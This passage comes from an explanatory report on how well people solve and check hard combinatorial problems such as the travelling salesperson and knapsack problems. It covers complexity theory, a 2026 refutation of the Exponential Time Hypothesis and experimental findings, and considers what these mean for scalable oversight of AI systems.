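# How well people solve and check hard combinatorial problems, and what this means for overseeing AI

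## Hard combinatorial problems and what it means to check an answer

In a combinatorial problem, the answer is an arrangement or selection from a very large but finite number of possibilities. Planning a courier's delivery route is one example, and drawing up a staff rota is another. Because the possibilities are finite, listing them all and keeping the best always works in principle. In practice the list is usually far too long, and for many of these problems nobody knows a method that is fast on every case. Yet a computer can often confirm in an instant that a proposed answer does what its author says. This difference interests designers of schemes for supervising AI systems because it suggests that people might be able to judge work they could not have done themselves. How much it should reassure them depends on what "confirm" means.

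### Four problems

In the travelling salesperson problem (TSP), the solver has a set of points and looks for the shortest closed route that visits every point once. A closed route can start anywhere, so any point can be fixed as the start. The other $n-1$ points can follow in $(n-1)!$ orders. This counts every route twice, once in each direction, so there are $(n-1)!/2$ different routes. Five points have 12 routes and ten points have 181,440. Twenty points have about $6 \times 10^{16}$, and a computer that measured a billion routes a second would need nearly two years to measure them all.

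In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the solver chooses the items with the greatest total value that stay within a weight limit. Each item is either in or out, so $n$ items make $2^n$ possible loads, counting the empty one and those that are too heavy. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, use a shopping version of this problem to criticise a standard theory of rational choice, which assumes that people can rank every option open to them. Ten goods make 1,024 possible baskets, and the shopper would have to check each one against a budget. A typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 items, so the number of possible baskets has over twelve thousand digits.

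In the vertex cover problem, the solver is given a graph, which is a set of dots (vertices) joined by lines (edges), and looks for the smallest set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. If the vertices are tasks and the edges are clashes between them, a cover is a set of tasks whose removal leaves no clashes, and the smallest cover removes the fewest tasks. *The Role of the Goal in Solving Hard Computational Problems* (Carruthers, Stege and Masson, 2018) shows a graph with 13 vertices and 18 edges for which six vertices are enough. Distances don't matter in this problem, so the graph can be redrawn with its vertices in new places without changing the problem, which is one reason psychologists like to compare it with the TSP.

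The last of the four problems, 3SAT, is to decide whether a set of variables can be given true/false values so that every clause holds. A clause is a list of three conditions ("x is true, or y is false, or z is true"), and it holds if at least one of them does. In *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a news report for China Science Daily, 许 (2026) compares the variables to switches and the clauses to rules that each name three switches and a position for each. Ten switches have about a thousand settings, and a few hundred have more settings than the observable universe has atoms. Engineers can translate many practical questions in chip design and scheduling into this form.

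A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy. Twenty names can be arranged in forty times as many orders as there are routes through twenty points, but an office clerk can easily put them in alphabetical order, because a simple sorting procedure finds the right order without trying the others. For the four problems above, nobody has found a comparable procedure that works on every instance, meaning every particular case of the problem, such as one set of twenty points.

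### Decision, search, optimization, and the class NP

Each of the first three problems comes in three versions, which Carruthers and colleagues set out for vertex cover. In the decision version, the solver must say whether a graph has a cover of at most $k$ vertices. In the search version, the solver must also produce such a cover if there is one. In the optimization version, the solver must find the smallest cover. 3SAT is a decision problem with an obvious search version, but it has no "best" assignment to look for.

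The decision and optimization versions are closer in difficulty than they look. Suppose a machine could answer any decision question about covers at once. The smallest cover of the graph with 13 vertices has some size between 0 and 13, so a user who halved the range with each question would find that size in at most four questions. The machine would answer "yes" for six vertices and "no" for five, so the smallest cover has six. Both answers are needed to establish this, and the "no" is harder to check.

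Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, sorts problems mainly by their decision versions. P is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size, such as its square or cube. Doubling the size of the instance then multiplies the work by a fixed factor, whereas with a method that takes $2^n$ steps, each item added to the instance doubles the work.

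NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" when given a suitable answer. That answer is an example of a certificate, which is evidence that lets a checker test a claim without solving the problem from scratch. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve the problem quickly doesn't need a certificate. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. The decision versions of the four problems here are both NP-hard and in NP, which makes them NP-complete. So a fast general method for loading knapsacks would also yield one for 3SAT. The P versus NP question is whether any such method exists, and hence whether P and NP are the same class.

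### Four things that checking can mean

The definition of NP guarantees an easy check, but of a narrow kind. Someone holding a proposed answer might want to know any of the following:

1. Does it obey the rules and reach a stated target?
2. Is it better than some other answer?
3. Is it the best possible answer?
4. If nobody has produced an answer that reaches the target, is it true that none exists?

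A knapsack problem with three items shows how much these differ. The weight limit is 10. Item A weighs 6 and is worth 30. Items B and C each weigh 5 and are worth 20.

To check the claim that some load is worth at least 40, with B and C as the certificate, the checker adds the weights 5 and 5, confirms that 10 is within the limit, and adds the values 20 and 20. To check a route, the checker confirms that every point appears once and adds up the distances. For a vertex cover, the checker goes through the edges one at a time, and as Carruthers and colleagues observe, each edge check is independent of the others, so the checker needs to keep very little in mind. The work grows roughly in proportion to the size of the instance. Membership in NP guarantees this kind of check only for "yes" answers. If the checker tests A against the target of 40, A fails, but this doesn't show whether another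 load would succeed.

Comparing two answers is also easy for a machine, for a reason that has little to do with NP. Once the totals are known, the load of B and C beats the load of A because 40 is more than 30. (Routes through points on a plane are harder to compare exactly, because their lengths can involve sums of square roots, and nobody knows a fast method guaranteed to tell two nearly equal sums apart. Rounding the distances removes the difficulty.) However, a comparison ranks only the answers being compared. A judge who sees A alone and B alone will rightly prefer A, which is worth 30, even though a load worth 40 was available. The judge can't tell from this comparison that A has an optimality gap, the amount by which an answer falls short of the best possible one, of 25 per cent.

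Somebody might choose A by using a greedy rule, a heuristic that always takes the option that looks best at the moment. A heuristic is a quick rule that usually gives a good answer but carries no guarantee. Here the natural greedy rule is to pack by value per unit of weight. A yields 5 per unit and B and C yield 4, so the packer takes A. That leaves 4 units of room, which is too little for either of the other items, so the packer stops at a value of 30. The load looks finished because it obeys the limit and nothing more fits. Carruthers and colleagues describe the counterpart in vertex cover, where a cover can be "minimal", meaning that removing any vertex would leave an edge uncovered, and still be larger than the smallest cover. Testing for this kind of local completeness takes little effort, and a person could easily mistake it for a test of whether the answer is the best one.

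Pointing to B and C is enough to show that A is not the best load, but showing that B and C are the best requires an argument that covers every possible load. One way is to check all eight. Three exceed the limit (A with B, A with C, and all three items together), and the other five are worth 0, 20, 20, 30 and 40. A quicker way is to notice that A leaves no room for another item, so the only permitted load containing A is worth 30, and that the best load without A is both remaining items. The argument is short here because there are only three items, with convenient weights. Forty items make more than a trillion loads, and their weights may offer no shortcut.

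The claim that no load reaches some target, say 45, is also true, but no single load can show it. An answer with a given value is the best possible exactly when it obeys the rules, has that value, and no permitted answer has a higher one. The first two conditions are simple to confirm. The whole difficulty is in the third, which says that something does not exist, like the claim that there is no cover of five vertices or that a 3SAT formula has no satisfying assignment.

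No known kind of certificate is always short for such statements. Whether one exists is an open question, and most complexity theorists expect that none does. Particular instances are often easier, and optimization software can frequently prove that an answer is the best or close to it. Without such software, a person is unlikely to be able to confirm this. Carruthers and colleagues argue that to be certain a cover is the smallest, a solver must rule out every smaller one, and that holding even a small fraction of the candidates in mind exceeds working memory on all but trivial instances.

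If somebody wrongly claims that A is the best load, showing a better load is enough to refute them. But the checker has to find that better load, which is the original problem again. A checker who searches for ten minutes without finding one has some evidence that the claim is true, but how much depends on how well they search.

### P versus NP after October 2026

P versus NP is still open, but a stronger conjecture about 3SAT has been disproved. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least about $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes this as a claim about worst-case time. If true, the hypothesis would have implied that P ≠ NP.

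On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that one of its models had proved the hypothesis false. A day later, Anthropic published a separate refutation in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of that refutation on October 16 without human input. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, which the question doesn't require. Both companies supplied versions of their proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step.

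The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a modest factor for the length of the formula, it is

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent still grows with $n$, but a little more slowly than $n$ itself, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. If one ignores the constant hidden in the $O$ and takes logarithms to base 2, the factor multiplying $n$ is 1 at 65,536 variables and drops to one half only at $2^{256}$ variables, a number with 78 digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the paper's own parameters that the version attaining the bound above tries every possibility on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

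There are therefore no practical consequences for solving 3SAT for now, but the theoretical consequences are considerable. Researchers had used the hypothesis, and a stronger variant that is refuted along with it, to argue that known methods for many other problems were about as good as they could be. One such result was that the obvious method for finding $k$ dots in a graph that are all joined to one another was essentially the best possible. Such conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow notes, but the arguments for them relied on a premise that no longer holds.

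The best known algorithms for the TSP still take roughly $2^n$ steps, and those for subset sum, a simpler relative of the knapsack problem, still take roughly $2^{n/2}$. Rewriting a TSP instance as a 3SAT formula does not help, because it adds too many variables, as Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity. If $n$ points become something like $n^2$ variables, a slight saving in the exponent still leaves far more work than solving the TSP directly. 许 seems to overstate the result in calling the refutation an important step towards settling P versus NP. Proving that P equals NP would take a polynomial method for 3SAT, and the new algorithms are far from polynomial. The refutation does not show that P and NP differ either, since it only removes one conjecture that would have implied this.

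Lean could confirm every step of the formal proof, but according to 许, Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version completely unreadable, and outside experts enlisted by the company rewrote it more intelligibly before publication. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". Someone also had to check that the formal statement was the right one. Szeider did, and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound that is still good enough.

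### From worst cases to a person with twenty points

P versus NP concerns how the work of solving a problem and checking an answer grows with the size of the instance, in the worst case, for a machine that makes no mistakes. A person with twenty points on a sheet of paper differs in all three respects, so the theory doesn't imply that people will find checking easier than solving.

The twenty points may be nowhere near a worst case. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow remarks that good tools now solve, or approximate well, many practical instances of NP-complete problems, including the TSP. The theory also describes how difficulty grows with the number of points, which doesn't settle how hard the problem is at any one size. When $n$ is 20, $2^n$ is only about a million, so a laptop running one of the better algorithms finds the shortest route almost at once,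 even though the problem is NP-hard and there are tens of quadrillions of routes. The theory doesn't describe how a person would solve the problem either. Someone looking at the points may see clusters and an outline, and sketch a decent route after considering only a handful of alternatives.

Checking an answer can be harder for people than the theory suggests, even though finding one can be easier. A formula with 500 clauses contains 1,500 conditions. A computer runs through them in well under a millisecond, and the theory rightly classifies this as easy. A person checking by hand may skip a line, misread a "not", or get bored partway through. Only experiments on people can settle whether a gap in difficulty between finding and checking remains, and on which problems.

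This matters for scalable oversight, which covers methods for helping people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for unaided people to judge. Typically, an AI system produces the work and a person, perhaps with help from other software, decides whether to accept it. Many such plans assume that a person can check an answer more easily than produce it, an assumption that has both defenders and critics. Combinatorial problems are unusually well suited to testing it, because an experimenter can compute the best answer to a modest instance in advance and then score people on both solving and judging. The experimenter has to specify which check the person is making. A supervisor who receives a delivery plan from an AI system may ask whether it visits every customer, whether it is shorter than last week's, or whether a much shorter one exists that the system missed or did not offer. Complexity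 theory shows that the first two questions are easy for a computer, but it doesn't establish that any of the three is easy for a person.

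## How people draw short routes through a set of points

People are unusually good at one of these hard problems, finding a short route through a set of points. An untrained adult asked to draw the shortest closed route through 30 dots on a page can draw a reasonably short one in about a minute. Nearly all the experiments use the Euclidean traveling salesman problem (TSP), in which the dots lie on a flat surface and the distance between two dots is measured in a straight line.

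### How good the routes are

Research on how people draw short routes took its present form in 1996, with one experiment on 10-point problems and another on 20-point problems. The participants' routes came close to the best known ones and were, on average, shorter than 99.9 per cent of random routes. That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because a route through ten points can be shorter than 99.9 per cent of the 181,440 possible routes and still be longer than about 180 others. A better measure is the optimality gap, which is how much longer a route is than the shortest possible one.

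van Rooij, Schactman and colleagues (2006), in *Perceptual or Analytical Processing?*, worked out what gap to expect from somebody with no skill at all. With points placed at random in a square, a route that visits them in random order is on average 81 per cent longer than the best one at 10 points, and 133 per cent longer at 15. Their 18 adult participants worked at their own pace with pencil and eraser on problems of 5, 10 and 15 points. Their average gap was 2.0 per cent.

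Gaps are wider on larger problems, up to a point. In 2006 Dry, Lee and colleagues, in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, gave 40 people one problem at each of twelve sizes, from 10 points to 120. Participants drew links with a mouse, could undo them, and had as long as they liked. The average gap rose with the number of points and levelled off at about 11 per cent beyond 70 points. (The researchers estimated the best routes with a search method that doesn't guarantee them, so the true gaps may be a little larger.)

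Dry and colleagues separated thinking time from drawing time by having five other people trace finished routes as fast as they could, then subtracting the tracing times. The total times fit a straight line well, at about 6 seconds plus 1.7 seconds per point, or three and a half minutes for 120 points. For thinking time alone, growth proportional to $n \ln n$ fits slightly better than growth proportional to $n$, but the data can't really distinguish the two. The data count heavily against growth with $n^2$, by a factor of more than a billion for the total times. People who take only about twice as long for twice as many points can't be searching more than a tiny fraction of the possible routes.

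*Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed by far the largest dataset, 20.8 million routes that 1,107 people drew in a game on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. The average gap rose steadily from 6.2 per cent at 10 points to 11.0 per cent at 24. Dry's participants reached 11 per cent only at around 70 points, but they were under less pressure. The game allowed two seconds per point, gave no feedback on length, and rewarded players for finishing many problems, not for drawing short routes. Players spent an average of 8.7 seconds on 24 points, whereas Dry's participants, at their pace, would have taken about 47. The figure of "about 10 per cent" that researchers often quote seems to reflect people's effort as much as their ability.

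People seldom find the best route, except on small problems. The adults in van Rooij's experiment found it 42 per cent of the time, and in the WeChat game the share of players who got every step right fell almost to zero at 24 points. A crowd does much better. The game collected about 139 routes for each problem, and at 24 points the shortest of them was on average only 0.3 per cent longer than the best possible route. A machine can easily pick out the shortest route collected, but measuring that gap took a solver, a program that finds the best route and proves that no other is shorter.

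The gap between people's routes and the shortest route grows roughly linearly with the number of points, $n$, while the number of possible routes grows far faster. Researchers have sometimes found this remarkable, but van Rooij and colleagues object that the number of routes is a different thing from their lengths. In a square of fixed size, a random route has an expected length proportional to $n$, because each of its $n$ links has the same expected length, about 0.52 times the side of the square. The length of the shortest route grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ when $n$ is large. The ratio of the two therefore also grows like $\sqrt{n}$, so even if somebody joined the points at random, their gap would eventually grow more slowly than linearly. The small size of people's gaps therefore needs explaining more than their slow growth does.

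### Working inwards from the outer boundary

A rubber band stretched tight around all the points would form a polygon called the convex hull, with some of the points at its corners and the rest inside. The hull most often passes through six of ten random points, but through only about a dozen of 120.

The hull matters because a shortest route always visits the hull points in their order around the boundary, though it may visit interior points between them. *Enhanced Filtering Algorithms for the Euclidean Traveling Salesperson Problem and its variants* (2026) uses this fact to reduce a solver's work. Once the solver has fixed a clockwise direction, it can rule out all direct links between hull points except those from each point to the next one clockwise.

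In *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem*, MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle (2000) proposed that people base their routes on the hull. In their account, the visual system picks out this boundary automatically. The solver then follows it, taking in nearby interior points on the way from each boundary point to the next. A related algorithm, cheapest insertion, starts with the hull as its route and repeatedly inserts an interior point, choosing the point and position that lengthen the route least.

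If people work like this, a problem's difficulty should come from its interior points, because the solver has to decide where to fit each one in. The 1996 experiments supported that prediction. *A Comparison of Heuristic and Human Performance on Open Versions* (MacGregor, Chronicle and Ormerod, 2006) added a different kind of support by comparing three heuristics with people on open routes, which don't return to the start. A hull heuristic fitted the human routes better overall than going to the nearest unvisited point or avoiding crossed lines.

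However, the early problems may have favoured the hull account. Marupudi, Harsch and colleagues (2021), in *The role of clustering in the efficient solution*, point out that the experimenters designed these problems to vary the number of hull points, and this made the arrays roughly circular. When other researchers used more random arrays, participants did better on problems with relatively more interior points. The geometry of crossed lines raises a more basic objection to the hull account.

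### Why the shortest route never crosses itself

Four points, A, B, C and D, lie in order around the corners of a 10-centimetre square. The route A–C–B–D–A uses two sides and both diagonals, which cross in the middle. Each side is 10 centimetres long and each diagonal about 14.1, so the route is about 48.3 centimetres long. Replacing the diagonals with the other two sides, A–B and C–D, gives the route A–B–C–D–A, which is 40 centimetres long.

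The same repair works on any crossing. Suppose the link from P to Q crosses the link from R to S at a place X. Going from P to R by way of X is longer than going straight there, and so is going from Q to S by way of X. Adding the two gives

$$PQ + RS = (PX + XR) + (QX + XS) > PR + QS.$$

By the same reasoning, PS and QR together are shorter than the crossing pair. One of these two replacements splits the route into two loops, but the other keeps it a single closed route. Any route that crosses itself can therefore be shortened, so the shortest route has no crossings.

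The rule about the hull follows from this. Let A, B, C and D now be four hull points in order around the boundary, and suppose a route goes from A to C, perhaps through interior points, without visiting B or D. That stretch divides the polygon in two, with B on one side and D on the other. The rest of the route has to visit both, so it must cross the stretch. A route with no crossings therefore has to visit the hull points in order.

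A route can obey both rules and still be poor. If the square has a fifth point 1 centimetre inside the middle of side A–B, the best route visits that point between A and B and is 40.2 centimetres long. A route that visits it between C and D also has no crossings and takes the corners in order, but it is 50.6 centimetres long, or 26 per cent longer.

### Do people follow the hull or avoid crossings?

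Psychologists had reported that people's routes nearly always visit the hull points in order around the boundary and hardly ever cross themselves. The second finding explains the first, because a route that never crosses itself must visit the hull points in that order. People who avoid crossings will do this even if they never notice the boundary, so the order is not evidence that they use the hull.

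Only routes with crossings could provide such evidence, and they are rare. Van Rooij and colleagues put the share of adult routes with crossings or similar faults at no more than about 6 per cent. In seven sets of data from earlier experiments, 117 of 1,826 routes had a crossing, and 45 of those 117 (38 per cent) kept the hull order. That is low if following the hull is people's main strategy, but well above chance, since six hull points can be arranged round a loop in 60 ways and only one is right. The figure is weak evidence either way, because neither account predicts how often a mostly sensible route with one slip should keep the order.

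Avoiding crossings is at least the simpler idea, because people can easily see that a crossing makes a route longer than necessary. Some participants may even think the rules forbid crossings. Occasionally they draw a curved detour around a line that a straight link would have crossed.

Avoiding crossings can't be the whole method, however. About 28 per cent of all routes through 5 points are free of crossings. For 10 points the share is at most 0.2 per cent, but with 181,440 possible routes that can still mean over 360, many of which may be poor. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) listed the crossing-free routes for 21 small problems, leaving out any more than 30 per cent longer than the shortest route. They then compared the lengths of these routes with those their participants drew. The distributions of lengths differed on 20 of the 21 problems,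 so the participants were not just picking crossing-free routes at random.

### Grouping the points and joining the groups

Other researchers think people break the problem into parts. In 2000 Graham, Joshi and Pizlo proposed a pyramid model, inspired by the layered structure of the visual system. Their program blurs the picture so that neighbouring points merge into regions, and regions into larger ones. It plans a rough route through the largest regions, then fills in the details within each region, level by level. Dry and colleagues favour a simpler version, in which the visual system links each point to its nearest neighbour and the person then joins the resulting clusters. The number of clusters grows in proportion to the number of points, which would explain why the time people take grows almost linearly too. Nearest-neighbour links also never cross, which would help to explain why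 people's routes rarely cross themselves.

For this to work, people have to see stable groups. In *Clustering as a precursor to efficient and near-optimal solution of small instances* (2020), Marupudi, Rao and colleagues had people group the same dots twice, and the two groupings were very similar. In the 2021 experiment by Marupudi and colleagues, 46 students drew routes through 32 arrays twice, with half of the arrays upside down and mirrored the second time. A person's two routes shared 77 per cent of their links on average. On arrays with more clustering, the overlap was greater and the gaps were about 2 percentage points smaller. The students were no faster on these arrays, which the researchers had not expected.

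A more direct test followed. Marupudi, Harsch and colleagues (2022), in *Use of clustering in human solutions of the traveling salesperson problem*, had 67 students draw rings around the groups they saw in 40 arrays of 10 to 30 points. After five minutes of arithmetic, the students drew routes through the same arrays. The researchers then counted how many times each route passed from one group to another. A closed route through $c$ groups has to do this at least $c$ times. A route through $n$ points that does it $t$ times gets the score

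$$\frac{t-c}{n-c}.$$

A score of 0 means the route visits every point in a group before leaving it. With 20 points in four groups, a route that changes group six times scores 2/16, or 0.125. Fifty-two per cent of the students' routes scored 0, as did 43 per cent of those on the arrays with the most evenly spread points. Sashank Varma, one of the researchers, presented the 52 per cent figure in a 2025 talk, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem*. Varma proposed that people use a divide-and-conquer strategy in which they group the points, solve each group as a small TSP, and join the pieces.

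Random routes almost never scored 0, so the match is not due to chance. But any good route will tend to finish one group before moving to the next, because leaving a group and coming back adds distance. Marupudi and colleagues tested this by computing the shortest routes with a solver that had no information about the students' groups. These routes followed the groups about as closely as the students' own routes did, and more closely on the evenly spread arrays. Like the hull order, the 52 per cent may therefore be a by-product of drawing short routes, whatever the method. The students had also always grouped the dots first, which could have led them to think about groups as they drew.

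The timing of individual clicks is better evidence, because the shape of a finished route doesn't determine it. Once the researchers allowed for how far the hand had to move, students took about 50 milliseconds longer to enter a new group than to continue within one. This fits the idea that they pause to choose the next group. But the pause is short compared with the second or so that each extra point added in the 2021 experiment.

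Yan and colleagues compared several explicit methods with human routes on 50,000 problems, using another person's route for the same problem as a baseline. The greedy rule of always going to the nearest unvisited point did worse than the baseline on every measure. Two hull-based heuristics also fell below the baseline in the overall score, but that result depends heavily on the choice of measures. Cheapest insertion shared 57 per cent of its links with a human route, compared with 50 per cent for another person's route. It scored far below the baseline on measures that compare the order of visits, but these can penalise a route for following the same loop in the opposite direction.

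The shortest route shared the most links with people's routes, at 58 per cent, so it is a better guide to which links a person will draw than another person's attempt. Any method that gets close to the shortest route will therefore look fairly human. Kyritsis, Gulliver and colleagues (2018), in *Human behaviour in the Euclidean Travelling Salesperson Problem*, closely matched average human performance with another method, a modified nearest-neighbour rule that also takes account of each point's distance from the centre of the array.

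Yan and colleagues favour an explanation based on learning and search. They trained a neural network first on shortest routes and then by rewarding it for short routes of its own. For each problem, the network drew 100 routes and kept the shortest. It matched the players' routes best among the methods that used no human routes, with an overall score of 0.600 against 0.592 for the solver's shortest routes. Such a small difference is weak evidence for a theory of how people think, but the players' timing gives the explanation some independent support. Players spent longest before choosing their first point and then moved at a fairly even pace, as if they had planned a route and were carrying it out.

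### What children can do

If people rely mainly on perception to find short routes, children should be good at the task too. Van Rooij and colleagues gave the same 15 problems to 7-year-olds, 12-year-olds and adults. On average, their routes were 6.3, 3.6 and 2.0 per cent longer than the shortest route, respectively. The 7-year-olds found the shortest route through 15 points about one time in ten, although there are more than 40 billion possible routes.

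Younger participants also drew faulty routes more often. The share of routes that crossed themselves, revisited a point or went back along a link was 19.4 per cent in the youngest group, 7.6 per cent in the middle group and 3.7 per cent among adults. Only 2 of the adults' 268 routes crossed themselves in the ordinary sense. Most of their other faults were detours out to a point and back along the same line.

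The researchers conclude that people can get within about 7 per cent of the best route by perception alone, and that adults improve on this by reasoning. This conclusion assumes that 7-year-olds see much the same shapes in the dots as adults but reason much less about the task. Adults may also have been more patient, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much reasoning adds.

An earlier experiment by Vickers and colleagues, which van Rooij and colleagues describe, also suggests a mixture. One group tried to draw the shortest route, and another drew whatever route looked most natural or attractive. The two groups found the shortest route about equally often, and around 30 per cent of the "attractive" routes were identical to routes from the other group. But the attractive routes were longer on average and more varied, and some were spirals.

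### Trying again with feedback

Most experiments record a single attempt at each problem, but Acuña and Parada let people try as often as they liked. They studied 28 students in an online championship at a Chilean university. The students were a keen and able group, having qualified from a field of 68 by getting within 5 per cent of the best route on each of 28 problems. After every attempt, the game showed them how far their route was from the best one. They drew 6,441 routes, an average of 230 each, and practised for an average of 2.6 hours.

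Players' last attempts were significantly better than their first. To find out how they improved, Acuña and Parada compared each new attempt with the player's best route so far. They calculated "move quality" as the proportion of kept links that belonged to the shortest route minus the proportion of dropped links that did. If a player keeps 16 links, 12 of them correct, and drops 4, one of them correct, the move quality is 12/16 − 1/4, or 0.5. Changing links at random would give 0 on average, and dropping correct links at a higher rate than wrong ones would give a negative number.

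Move quality was reliably above zero, so the players tended to keep correct links, though nobody had told them which ones were correct. On one problem, a player found the shortest route on the 16th attempt. A computer search that changed routes at random and favoured improvements took about 1,600 steps in a lucky run, even though the researchers had limited it to routes that didn't cross themselves.

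This ability to tell good links from bad declined as the attempts went on. Every eight further attempts at a problem lowered move quality by up to 3.8 per cent, or by 2.6 per cent after adjusting for the problem's difficulty. Acuña and Parada suggest that players ran out of ideas and started changing links more or less at random. Part of the decline may also have occurred because players who had found the shortest route had no reason to go on, so the later attempts came disproportionately from players who were stuck. Good moves may also have become harder to find, because a route that is nearly right has few wrong links left. Players who made more attempts in total still ended up with shorter best routes.

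The players also had help that people seldom get outside a laboratory. A computer that already had the best route showed them the gap between that route and their own, so they always knew whether they could still improve.

### What the skill depends on

All of these strategies rely on people being able to see which links are short. They also work with city-block distances, which are measured along a grid of streets. Marupudi and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Walwyn and Navarro in which people did well on such problems. This is unsurprising, because points that are close on the page are also close on the grid, and uncrossing two links never lengthens the route, though it may not shorten it.

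Avoiding crossings and following the hull help less in three dimensions than on a flat picture. Two lines in space usually miss each other, so a bad route may have no crossing to show that it is bad. The hull becomes a surface, so there is no single order for visiting its points. Nearby points still form groups, so grouping should be the least affected of the three strategies.

The picture can mislead when links are not measured by distance. Suppose the corners of the square are four towns, a ticket along any side costs 10, and a flight along either diagonal costs 4. The crossed route A–C–B–D–A costs 28, while the route around the sides costs 40. The proof about crossings no longer applies, and neither an outline nor a cluster on the map shows which links are cheap. Planning real deliveries, with tolls and one-way streets, may be more like this example than like a student joining dots.

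## How people search without a helpful picture, and whether they know when they have finished

People find much worse routes when the picture doesn't match the distances. Yadav, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *How Well Can Humans Approximate Optimality in Computationally Hard Problems?*, gave 24 people TSP problems with ten cities. The travel times came from a real layout of points, but the screen showed the cities in random positions, and participants knew this. They had 90 seconds per problem and had to read the 45 travel times off the lines between the cities, although the computer kept a running total. Their routes were on average more than a fifth longer than the best route, which they found only 4 per cent of the time. Players of the WeChat game, who had 20 seconds for ten points and an accurate picture, drew routes 6.2 per cent too long.

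The crowded display may explain part of the difference, but people also have to work differently when they have no shape to follow. They try something, look at the total, change something and look again, and eventually decide to stop. To know that no better answer exists, they would have to know something about all the answers they haven't tried.

### Packing a knapsack by hand

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) recorded such searches click by click. Twenty people aged 18 to 30 each tried eight knapsack instances twice, making 320 attempts. Each item appeared as a square showing its value and weight, and participants clicked on it to put it in or take it out. The computer displayed the load's total value and weight and blocked any item that would have exceeded the weight limit, so participants didn't have to check the limit or do the sums. They had four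 minutes per attempt and were told to press the space bar when they believed they had found the best load. They earned up to $4 per attempt, in proportion to the value of the load they submitted.

Participants found the best load in 37.4 per cent of attempts, but their submitted loads averaged 97.4 per cent of the best load's value. Adding items at random until nothing more fitted would achieve 85.3 per cent on average, so participants closed about four fifths of the gap between random packing and the best load. Success rates ranged from 3 to 74 per cent across instances and from 6 to 56 per cent across participants.

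Participants tried about 14 different full loads per attempt, out of an average of 1,381 per instance. Picking 14 at random would have found the best one about 10 per cent of the time, so participants were searching in some systematic way.

The submitted loads came closest in value to the best load on the instances where the fewest people found it. Murawski and Bossaerts suggest that people put more effort into harder instances, though they can't explain how people recognised which ones were harder. Another possibility is that some instances have many loads worth almost as much as the best one, which makes it easy to get close but hard to find the best. A load's value was also a poor guide to how many items separated it from the best load (the average correlation was only −0.22). A person whose load is 1 per cent short may still need to exchange several items, and can't tell this from the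 total on the screen.

### Greedy at first, then small swaps

Participants tended to begin with the items that had the highest value per unit of weight, as in the greedy rule. Once the knapsack was full, they swapped items, mostly removing ones they had added recently. They seldom revisited their earliest choices, even wrong ones. As a result, the more items by which the first full load differed from the best load, the more items by which the final load differed from the best load too.

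Murawski and Bossaerts attribute this to memory. People may forget why they chose an item early and keep it because they assume they had a good reason. Keeping early items is also often sensible, because items with a high value for their weight usually belong in the best load.

The three-item knapsack from earlier shows how this habit can fail. A greedy packer takes A first, for 30, which leaves no room for B or C, although those two fit together and are worth 20 each. To reach the best load, the packer has to remove A, and the total then goes from 30 to 0, to 20 and finally to 40. Somebody who swaps one item at a time and keeps only improvements will never get there, because replacing A with B or C lowers the total to 20.

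Sahni-*k* measures how much help the greedy rule needs on a given instance. It comes from an algorithm by the computer scientist Sartaj Sahni that tries every set of *k* items as a starting load, completes each one with the greedy rule, and keeps the best result. An instance's Sahni-*k* is the smallest *k* for which this algorithm finds the best possible load. If the greedy rule succeeds unaided, *k* is 0. In the three-item example *k* is 1, because a packer who starts with B has to skip A, which no longer fits, and then takes C. With ten items there are 10 starting sets when *k* is 1, 45 when it is 2, and 210 when it is 4.

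Participants found the best load less often as Sahni-*k* rose. Bossaerts and other colleagues had found the same decline in an earlier experiment with 124 people and the same instances. On instances with a high *k*, participants who exchanged several items at a time did better than those who exchanged few, as expected if small swaps can't reach the best load. Eight instances are too few to separate *k* from the other things that make a knapsack hard, which the next section covers. Nobody can work out *k* without knowing the best load, so the measure can't help the person doing the packing.

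Searching longer doesn't necessarily help. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 people eight knapsack instances in each of four sessions, once after a placebo and once after each of three stimulant drugs. Across all sessions, participants found the best load in 50.3 per cent of attempts. After methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt and made about six more moves. The drugs didn't significantly change how often people found the best load, and the loads people submitted after taking them were worth slightly less. People also started from a worse position, because their first full loads had fewer items in common with the best one.

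Different people searched in different places. In the experiment by Murawski and Bossaerts, each person visited on average 3.6 per cent of the permitted loads, including those that weren't yet full, while the twenty people together visited 42.1 per cent. On every instance, at least one of them found the best load quickly, so a computer could have found it by picking the most valuable load from the twenty people's attempts. Without a solver, though, neither the participants nor anyone looking at their loads could have been sure that it was the best.

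### Did people know they had the best load?

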